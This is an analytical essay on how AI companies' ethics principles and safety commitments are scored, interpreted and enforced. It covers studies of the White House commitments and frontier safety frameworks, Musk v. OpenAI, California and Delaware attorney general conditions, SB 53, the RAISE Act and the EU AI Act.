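All 19 mentioned fairness, 18 mentioned transparency or explainability, and 17 mentioned safety or security. But de Laat warned that these terms "leave ample room for interpretation". Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. The bank could explain how the system reached its prediction, or list the facts that mattered most, such as income and past debts. It could also tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, perhaps another $5,000 a year in income. A bank that offers only one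 of these explanations can still call its system explainable.

After examining the wording, de Laat looked at what the companies had done and found that only about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mostly by developing software tools and releasing them for anyone to use. De Laat thought it unfair to accuse those three of "ethics washing", or adopting the appearance of ethics out of self-interest.

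### From eight commitments to 30 tests

The 2023 White House commitments gave researchers a shared text for comparing companies. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on words from the text, which produced 480 scores.

The four researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every test, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. When the two disagreed on a score, all four discussed it until they agreed.

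The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, but yes-or-no answers often match by chance. In the final scores, companies passed about 53% of the tests. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50). By that rough estimate, the scorers' initial agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

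Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. They made their criteria more exact as they went along, so the finished tests may be easier to apply consistently than the 76% suggests. Having two new scorers use those criteria would help test this.

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the paper's latest version, from October 2025. Different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% or 54%.

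Averages and totals can hide divergence. Nvidia and Salesforce each passed 15 of the 30 tests, but not the same 15.

| What companies committed to do | Tests | Average | Nvidia | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 25% | 50% |
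| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 86% | 57% |
| Research and manage risks to society | 4 | 55% | 25% | 75% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 33% | 67% |

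The two companies must differ on at least eight tests. Nvidia did more to test its models and report on them, and Salesforce did more on social risks and public benefits. Comparing rows measures divergence better than comparing totals, which make these companies look identical.

The average score for protecting model weights depends on how Palantir is scored. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models, so the commitment hardly applies to it. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero, which is the figure in the abstract, and 23% if it gets full marks by default, as in the detailed results. Both averages are low because ten of the other 15 companies scored zero and none passed all three tests, which cover secure storage, insider threats and limiting access to staff who need it.

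Automatic passes also inflate the 92% for marking AI-generated content. Companies whose main models produce no audio or images passed all four marking tests automatically. Without those four passes, Nvidia would score 11 out of 26, or 42%, instead of 50%.

Rankings also depend on the weighting. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% if every test counts equally. Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if every commitment counts equally, mainly because it did better than Google on rewarding outsiders, a commitment with only two tests.

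The companies sometimes judged themselves by a different reading of the commitments. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information beyond what was already public, the test that Birch passes and Alder fails. Meta still earned three of the four points on other evidence. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws, but scored zero because it hadn't said that the program covered its AI systems.

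### Commitment seven

Wang and colleagues single out the seventh commitment as especially vague. Its title refers to research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy", and its text lists several things that companies "commit generally" to doing. Wang and colleagues wrote four tests for it.

| Words in the commitment | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
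|---|---|---|
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | A named team with the resources and authority to deal with risks | 2 |
| "advancing AI safety research" | Research or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations | 12 |
| "advancing privacy" | Efforts to reduce privacy risks in language models' output or in stored user data | 10 |
| "protecting children" | Action against child sexual abuse material, such as a partnership with a child-protection group | 11 |

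The commitment ends with a promise to "proactively manage the risks of AI", which has no separate test, and it would be hard to write one that any of the 16 companies could fail.

Google was the only company to pass all four tests. It had made trust and safety assessments part of its process for launching a model, which counted as empowering its trust and safety team. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed that test because its documents didn't mention a trust and safety team. The two companies' results on this test may differ partly because of what they call their safety staff.

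Adobe failed the test on safety research because Wang and colleagues didn't count its fairness research as AI safety research. Adobe could reasonably object that the commitment's title mentions bias and discrimination. If fairness research had counted, Adobe's score for the commitment would have risen from 25% to 50%.

Meta passed the test on children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child abuse. But it also encrypts messages on its platforms so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which prevents it from detecting abuse material in them. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. If they had withheld the point because of the encryption, Meta would have dropped from 75% to 50%. Yet encryption also protects privacy, and the same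 sentence lists both aims for companies to advance without ranking them.

Wang and colleagues question whether commitments as general as this one are meaningful. Their doubt is reasonable for "protecting children", because any large company can show it has done something to protect them. It applies less to the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in a company's AI models, because a company either pays them or it doesn't.

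### Which models the promises covered

The scope of the commitments also changed between the first two rounds of signing. In July 2023 they covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

Suppose a company, Ginkgo, has a model a year behind the leaders and is about to release one only six months behind. Under the July wording, most of the commitments wouldn't apply to the new model. Under the September wording, Ginkgo should have experts test it, guard its weights and report on its risks. A revision of the wording, rather than drift, made the commitments relevant to companies that never lead the field.

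Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, a choice that fits the September wording best. One of the seven July signatories could argue that its flagship was never ahead of the industry, so several of its zeros shouldn't count. The argument would be legalistic, but the July text supports it.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies hadn't promised to publish any, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A mediocre program for catching insider threats would pass that test if the company described it on its website, while an excellent secret program would score zero. Secrecy can be sensible, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

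The researchers also excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They gave OpenAI no credit for detecting insider threats, although they cited an article titled *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees* in the entry for that score. The exclusion is fair in that every company controls the evidence about itself, but it means the scores partly measure how well a company documents its work.

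In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with hers, which makes it less likely that the low scores come only from missing web pages.

The scores are weaker evidence on whether signing changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies passed the test on reporting what their models can do, which they have to tell customers anyway. None passed the test on helping citizens understand the technology, a task with less commercial value.

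Supporters of voluntary commitments could reply that low scores are normal for a first attempt. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people told Transformer the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. This is a fair defense of having made them, but the same flexibility led two careful scorers to disagree about a quarter of the time.

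### Each company's own "intolerable" risk

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be "intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can both keep the commitments even if one accepts a risk that the other would refuse.

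Anyone can easily check whether a company has published a framework at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that 12 companies had. Six others had made the commitment but published nothing, which is a clear breach: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The 12 published frameworks differ in what they contain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine with capability thresholds, omitting those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Cohere also excludes nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it covers, arguing that research into how likely AI is to cause such harm is immature.

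Even companies that worry about the same danger set different limits. Suppose a model could help someone with a biology degree spread a disease that would kill about 500 people and seriously injure a few hundred more. Suppose also that a rival's free model already offers nearly the same help. The quotations below come from the 2025 frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues report them. Some define the harm a company wants to prevent, and others define how much a model must add to the danger.

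| Company | Relevant wording | Does the example cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from attacks that include weapons of mass destruction | Yes, on the number of deaths |
| OpenAI | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage on a scale of several hundred billion dollars | No, unless the economic damage is enormous |
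| Meta | The model "would uniquely enable" the attack | No, because the rival's model also enables it |
| Anthropic | The model "greatly increases" attackers' ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools" | Probably not, because the rival's model is such a tool |
| Google DeepMind | "Uplift in reference scenarios", with a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Unclear, because the terms have no stated measure |

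If the rival withdrew its model, the answers for Meta and Anthropic could change, even though the model being assessed would be as dangerous as before. The answers for xAI and OpenAI would stay the same, because their definitions concern the harm itself and not what the model adds to it.

The figures from xAI and OpenAI specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. A one-in-ten chance of 500 deaths is much worse than a one-in-a-million chance, and almost any useful biology model carries some tiny risk. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies defined its acceptable risk by combining a harm's severity with its probability. Two outsiders could therefore agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether a model was over the limit.

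Some companies loosened their wording within a few months. Google DeepMind's earlier framework mentioned help with "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating" weapon, but the next version replaced these with "uplift in reference scenarios". xAI's February 2025 draft framework set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, dropped both. xAI's Grok 4 model scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

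Anyone can compare the versions to find these revisions. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that its old wording was impractical or has simply weakened it. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment.

### Scoring the frameworks

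Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria while at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who is in charge. Each score runs from 0% to 100%, and a promise that a company "may" do something should score lower than a promise that it "will".

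Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues admit that a high-risk industry with decades of experience is a hard standard. But they calculated that a company matching the best score among the 12 on every criterion would get 54%. So the difficulty of the standard only partly explains the low scores, though smaller companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to deliver.

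The scores still involve judgment. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical capability threshold until it had adequate safeguards. In similar circumstances, xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Both companies got 50% on that criterion, despite the rule about "may". One researcher did the initial scoring in three of the areas and another did it in the fourth. Two others then reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers report no figure for how often separate scorers would agree, but they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

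The scores measured what companies promised, not whether they followed through. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. An ambitious framework would get a high score even if the company ignored it.

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3. Five companies also answered a survey. One area was safety frameworks, and the reviewers could consider more than the text of the documents.

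| Company | White House tests passed (evidence to 2024) | Framework score on 65 criteria (2025) | Framework grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Didn't sign | 16% | D |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |

Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% were measured against different standards, so they don't show that it got worse. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with nuclear plants and airlines. The order of the companies is more informative. The five companies in both framework ratings come in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in their ranking to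 Meta's more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's heavier use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They say other ratings also count safety research and other evidence of what companies do, which tends to favor Google DeepMind.

Anthropic kept the highest grade in July even though the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. The institute praised Anthropic's framework for being comparatively detailed and including commitments to third-party audits. The 2025 score in the table is for an older version that still contained the pause commitment.

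Outsiders can't check the index's grades as closely as the other two sets of scores, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and the institute publishes only the average grade. Seven reviewers who all give a C produce the same average as three who give an A, three who give an F and one who gives a C. In the second case, the reviewers would disagree sharply about what a good framework is, but the published grade wouldn't show it.

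The lowest grades are also hard to interpret. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, and the institute says all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek got an F.

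## Who decides what the words mean

Adobe didn't have to agree when Wang and colleagues decided that its fairness research wasn't AI safety research. Outside scorers can embarrass a company, but they have no authority over what its promises mean. The party with that authority is the *interpreter*. For most AI principles and commitments, that is the company that made them.

### A company that interprets its own promise

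Hazel, an invented company, promises in its published framework that "Outside experts will test every major new model before we release it." It has just finished version 4.5 of its model, which writes code far better than version 4.0. Outside testing would take three weeks, and a rival released a model on Monday. The head of product asks whether 4.5 is a "major" new model. Hazel's lawyers conclude that it is an update, because the engineers built it on the same base as 4.0. Hazel releases it that week without the testing, and reports in December that it had every major new model tested.

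Hazel chose the reading and then judged its own compliance. It can also amend the sentence if the word "major" causes trouble again. Taking away only one of these powers wouldn't help much. For example, an outside auditor who applied Hazel's definition would still confirm that 4.5 didn't need testing.

This arrangement tends to loosen a promise over time, even at an honest company. People at Hazel ask what "major" means when the strict reading is hard to follow, not when testers are available and the launch is months away. Most of Hazel's decisions about the word therefore come from cases in which it had a reason to read it narrowly. The team behind version 4.8 can then argue that its release isn't major because 4.5 was a bigger step and didn't count. Judges rely on earlier decisions too, but they hear both sides and usually publish their reasons.

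Letting companies interpret their own principles has advantages. Hazel's engineers know better than any judge whether 4.5 has dangerous new abilities, and they can decide in a day. They can also discuss weaknesses that would be unsafe to publish. Some companies also restrain themselves. Anthropic, for example, revised its pause commitment openly instead of reading it loosely, though nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

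### Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit by Elon Musk came closest to getting a court to interpret an AI company's mission. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually made 26 claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half before trial.

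The main claim at the trial was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by accepting money for a particular charitable purpose and then using it for something else. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately but indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's donations had created such a trust.

Musk's side read the mission as a promise to run a nonprofit that would develop open-source AI for everyone. Before donating, Musk wrote to Altman that governance was "critical", because he worried about funding a project that might later stray from its purpose. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it "widely to humanity". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that these messages became trial evidence.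 Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI broke its promise when it moved its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company, in which Microsoft invested $13 billion. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they said this left the nonprofit a "shell".

OpenAI read the mission as a goal it could pursue through a for-profit company. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) quoted its original certificate of incorporation, under which it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek" and "when applicable" both allow OpenAI to keep technology private. In April 2020, OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute", which covers selling access. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers also stressed that the nonprofit held a stake in the company worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded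 nonprofits in the world.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The two sides could agree that the nonprofit was rich and that the company held the technology, but they disagreed about whether the mission was to fund good works or to keep control of the technology. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" fits either reading.

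OpenAI also argued that there was no trust for Musk to enforce, because he had attached no conditions to his donations. It disputed his right to sue as well. Much of his money had gone through donor-advised funds, charities that take legal ownership of a donation and later pass it on, usually following the donor's advice. OpenAI argued that once Musk gave up control of the money and took the tax deduction, he had no legal interest left to protect. Shortly after the trial began, both sides filed further arguments over whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations. Musk said this solicitation gave him a right to sue under a statute (MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026)).

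The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision herself. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims.

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision "substantive", saying it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". The verdict did not settle what the mission means, even if Savitt is right about Musk's motives. Murray and Andhov, both law professors, make the same point about the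 verdict in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), and add that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

### Why drift is hard to bring to court

Musk had three years to sue, so his claims had to have arisen after August 5, 2021. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide before trial whether he sued in time, because the date his claims arose was a disputed question of fact.

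Time limits on lawsuits are reasonable, since memories fade and people build businesses on arrangements that nobody has challenged. But they work badly when a promise changes meaning slowly, because a claim may never be both strong enough to win and recent enough to bring. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and investors' returns were capped. One who waited for stronger evidence could be told in 2024 that the change had been obvious for years.

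Even a ruling on the merits might have left "benefits all of humanity" largely undefined. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and refused to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a trial about AI damaging humanity might happen one day, but "that is not this trial". If Musk had won, the court could have ordered up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit and undone the for-profit structure without deciding who must benefit from AGI, by how much or by when.

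Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested Musk would have difficulty, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Murray and Andhov expected the appeal to be confined to a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. In July, Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. Those claims concern competition, so the court is unlikely to interpret the mission when ruling on them either.

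### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

State attorneys general don't have Musk's problem with standing, because supervising charities is part of their job. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted. The attorney general is elected only by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

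Outsiders can also bring their own readings of a mission to an attorney general, who can act on them. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

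Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, on conditions that vary a good deal in how exact they are.

| Condition | What is definite | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds permit it | Who can stop a release | When the committee should do so |
| The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's | All of it | Nothing important |
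| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | They must ignore stockholders' financial interests | Which issues these are, and what the mission requires |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | None of those directors is an employee or manager | Whether other ties compromise them, which the company's board decides |
| The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission | At least one report a year | What counts as progress |
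| The foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission | The deadline | Whether the attorney general would object |
| OpenAI continues to take "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" | Very little | Which measures, and how effective they must be |

The most exact conditions concern who makes decisions and when OpenAI must tell the state about them. None defines a benefit to humanity. Specifying the process is a sensible way to handle wording that nobody can make precise in advance, provided the decision-makers are independent and informed. It helps that the committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

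Whether the rule about considering only the mission applies depends heavily on how OpenAI classifies a decision. Suppose OpenAI wants to offer a new model free to everyone a month early. The directors may consider the effect on stockholders if this is a pricing decision, but not if it is a safety decision. The campaign Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It also points out that OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

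The conditions have legal force in California. Under the memorandum with the state's attorney general, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The attorney general can also hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review a proposed change of control or mission. The state would have an easy case if OpenAI missed an annual report.

The case would be harder if the committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene, because the foundation's directors owe a duty to the mission. A judge would then have to interpret the mission, so intervention could settle what it means as well as punish a broken promise.

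Whether an attorney general would bring such a case is uncertain. Bonta has promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy" about going to court. But the California memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and requires OpenAI to give notice before moving its headquarters. A California attorney general who has to protect both humanity's interests and the state's economy may be slow to sue one of its most valuable companies.

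This kind of oversight also works only for charities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Under Delaware law, only its stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against its public benefit, so the people its mission is supposed to benefit can't sue unless they own enough stock. In a listed company, that means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

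### Frameworks with the force of law

Legislators have instead made companies publish safety frameworks and given those frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

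| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Who can act against a company | California's attorney general, in court | New York's attorney general, in court | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
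| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk, and failing to follow it is a violation. If SB 53 applied to Hazel, California's attorney general could sue over version 4.5, and a judge would have to decide whether it was a "major new model". Hazel's lawyers could argue for their reading, but they would no longer make the final decision.

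The court's authority would cover only what Hazel had chosen to promise. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company sets its risk thresholds and applies safeguards, but it doesn't require any particular threshold or safeguard. Hazel can also rewrite the sentence about outside testing whenever it likes. If the change is material, Hazel must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

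SB 53 makes drift riskier for a company while leaving revision easy. This is an improvement, because outsiders can see a revision and argue with the reasons for it. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Before 2026, breaking an exact promise could bring a company bad publicity. Now it can also lead to a lawsuit, while a promise to test models "where appropriate" is hard to break.

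SB 53 does define one important term. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A company whose own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, as OpenAI's did in 2025, still has to explain how it handles smaller disasters that meet the legal definition.

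The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Hazel might therefore escape a penalty for its December report if its reading of "major" was reasonable. But that defense covers only what Hazel wrote about its compliance, so it doesn't excuse releasing an untested model if the framework required a test.

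New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Judges regularly apply "unreasonable" in accident cases, so they could have developed a meaning for it that didn't depend on any company's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. But New York added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so the office may be able to clarify some terms without waiting for a lawsuit.

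The EU leaves companies the least room to interpret the rules for themselves. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can decide that a company hasn't done enough even if it fully followed its own framework, and the Court of Justice can review any fine. Hazel's lawyers can argue about what "mitigate" means but can't settle it, because it is a question of EU law.

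Companies still decide much of what the words mean. Under the code, which the Commission published in July 2025, each signatory sets its own risk tiers and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. But the code requires every signatory with such a model to cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory couldn't omit nuclear and radiological weapons, as Cohere did in its 2025 framework. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the act.

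The penalties differ even more than the powers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, according to Murray and Andhov. A 3% fine on $20 billion is $600 million, which is 600 times the most that California can demand for one violation. A company could treat $1 million as a minor cost of releasing a model three weeks early. However, the Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2, 2026, so it has had little time to make decisions about what the rules mean.

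### How a reasonable customer would read it

Consumer protection law starts from how readers understand a statement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for "deceptive" practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on something that matters to their choices. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

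Suppose Hazel advertises to hospitals that outside experts test every major new model. Many customers would assume that "major" included a version that writes code far better than the last one. Hazel's internal definition of the word wouldn't protect it, because the customers never saw that definition. The FTC used similar reasoning against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear, even though recipients had several easy ways to save them. Snapchat settled the case in 2014.

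The same law barely applies to broad principles. The FTC generally doesn't act against obvious exaggeration or statements of opinion that no reasonable customer would rely on. "Our AI will benefit all of humanity" is probably one of these, and few people choose a chatbot because of it. Consumer law can settle how ordinary readers would understand a specific claim in an advertisement or a safety report, but it gives companies no reason to make specific claims.

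### Reviewers whom the company appoints

A company can also voluntarily ask outsiders to check its work. The question it gives them mostly determines what they can settle. If Hazel gives an auditor its definition of "major" and asks whether it followed its framework, the auditor can catch a missing test but not a bad definition. The auditor can criticize the definition itself if Hazel asks whether it is reasonable.

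Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts review some of the company's risk reports, with access to most of the confidential material, and comment publicly on its reasoning. They can influence Anthropic by saying that it has misjudged a risk, but their reading isn't binding, so Anthropic can disagree and carry on.

Meta has gone further in content moderation. Its Oversight Board, which Meta set up and pays for through a trust, reviews decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual cases are binding. In May 2021 the board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump that January, but ruled that the suspension couldn't be "indefinite" because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty from those rules, and Facebook then set a term of two years.

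Meta complied after an outside body, the Oversight Board, told it what its own rules allowed. Meta still writes the rules and can ignore the board's recommendations for changing them. None of the frontier safety frameworks discussed earlier gives an outsider even that much power over a decision to release a model.

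## Drafting choices that limit drift

Hazel could choose what "major" meant because the word was vague and nobody else had authority to define it. A drafter can fix either problem without fixing the other. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements between states along three dimensions. *Obligation* is how firmly the text legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or bans. *Delegation* is how much authority outsiders have to interpret the text and settle disputes. An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, and AI texts vary in roughly the same way.

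| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Agreement between states | Similar AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | The OpenAI Foundation's duty to give California 21 days' notice of a change in the company's mission |
| High | Low | High | Early European rules on competition | The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks |
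| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven | Asilomar principle 14 |

Vague wording did fairly little harm to the European competition rules because courts and officials gradually gave them an exact meaning. It does more harm in the case in the last row. Abbott and colleagues point out that where courts are weak or rarely used, the parties a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. Most AI principles are in this position.

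Precision and delegation can partly replace each other, since a drafter can settle a question in the text or appoint someone to settle it later. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a very precise text may indicate a low level of delegation, presumably because it leaves an interpreter less to decide.

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A 50 mph speed limit is a rule, and a ban on reckless driving is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to apply, for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. Suppose Hazel would need 200 hours to agree on a definition of "major", and the definition would cut its lawyers' work on each release from 25 hours to five. Hazel would recover the 200 hours after ten releases. Defining "extreme emergency"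 in equal detail would probably waste time, because the question may never come up.

### Who must do what

A drafter first has to specify who must act. If a principle names nobody, everyone can endorse it and wait for someone else to act, as with Asilomar principle 15 on sharing AI's economic gains. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al.) recommends tailoring commitments to particular companies or to a particular role in the AI supply chain. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Tailoring requires more negotiation, and without a single shared text, outsiders find it harder to compare companies.

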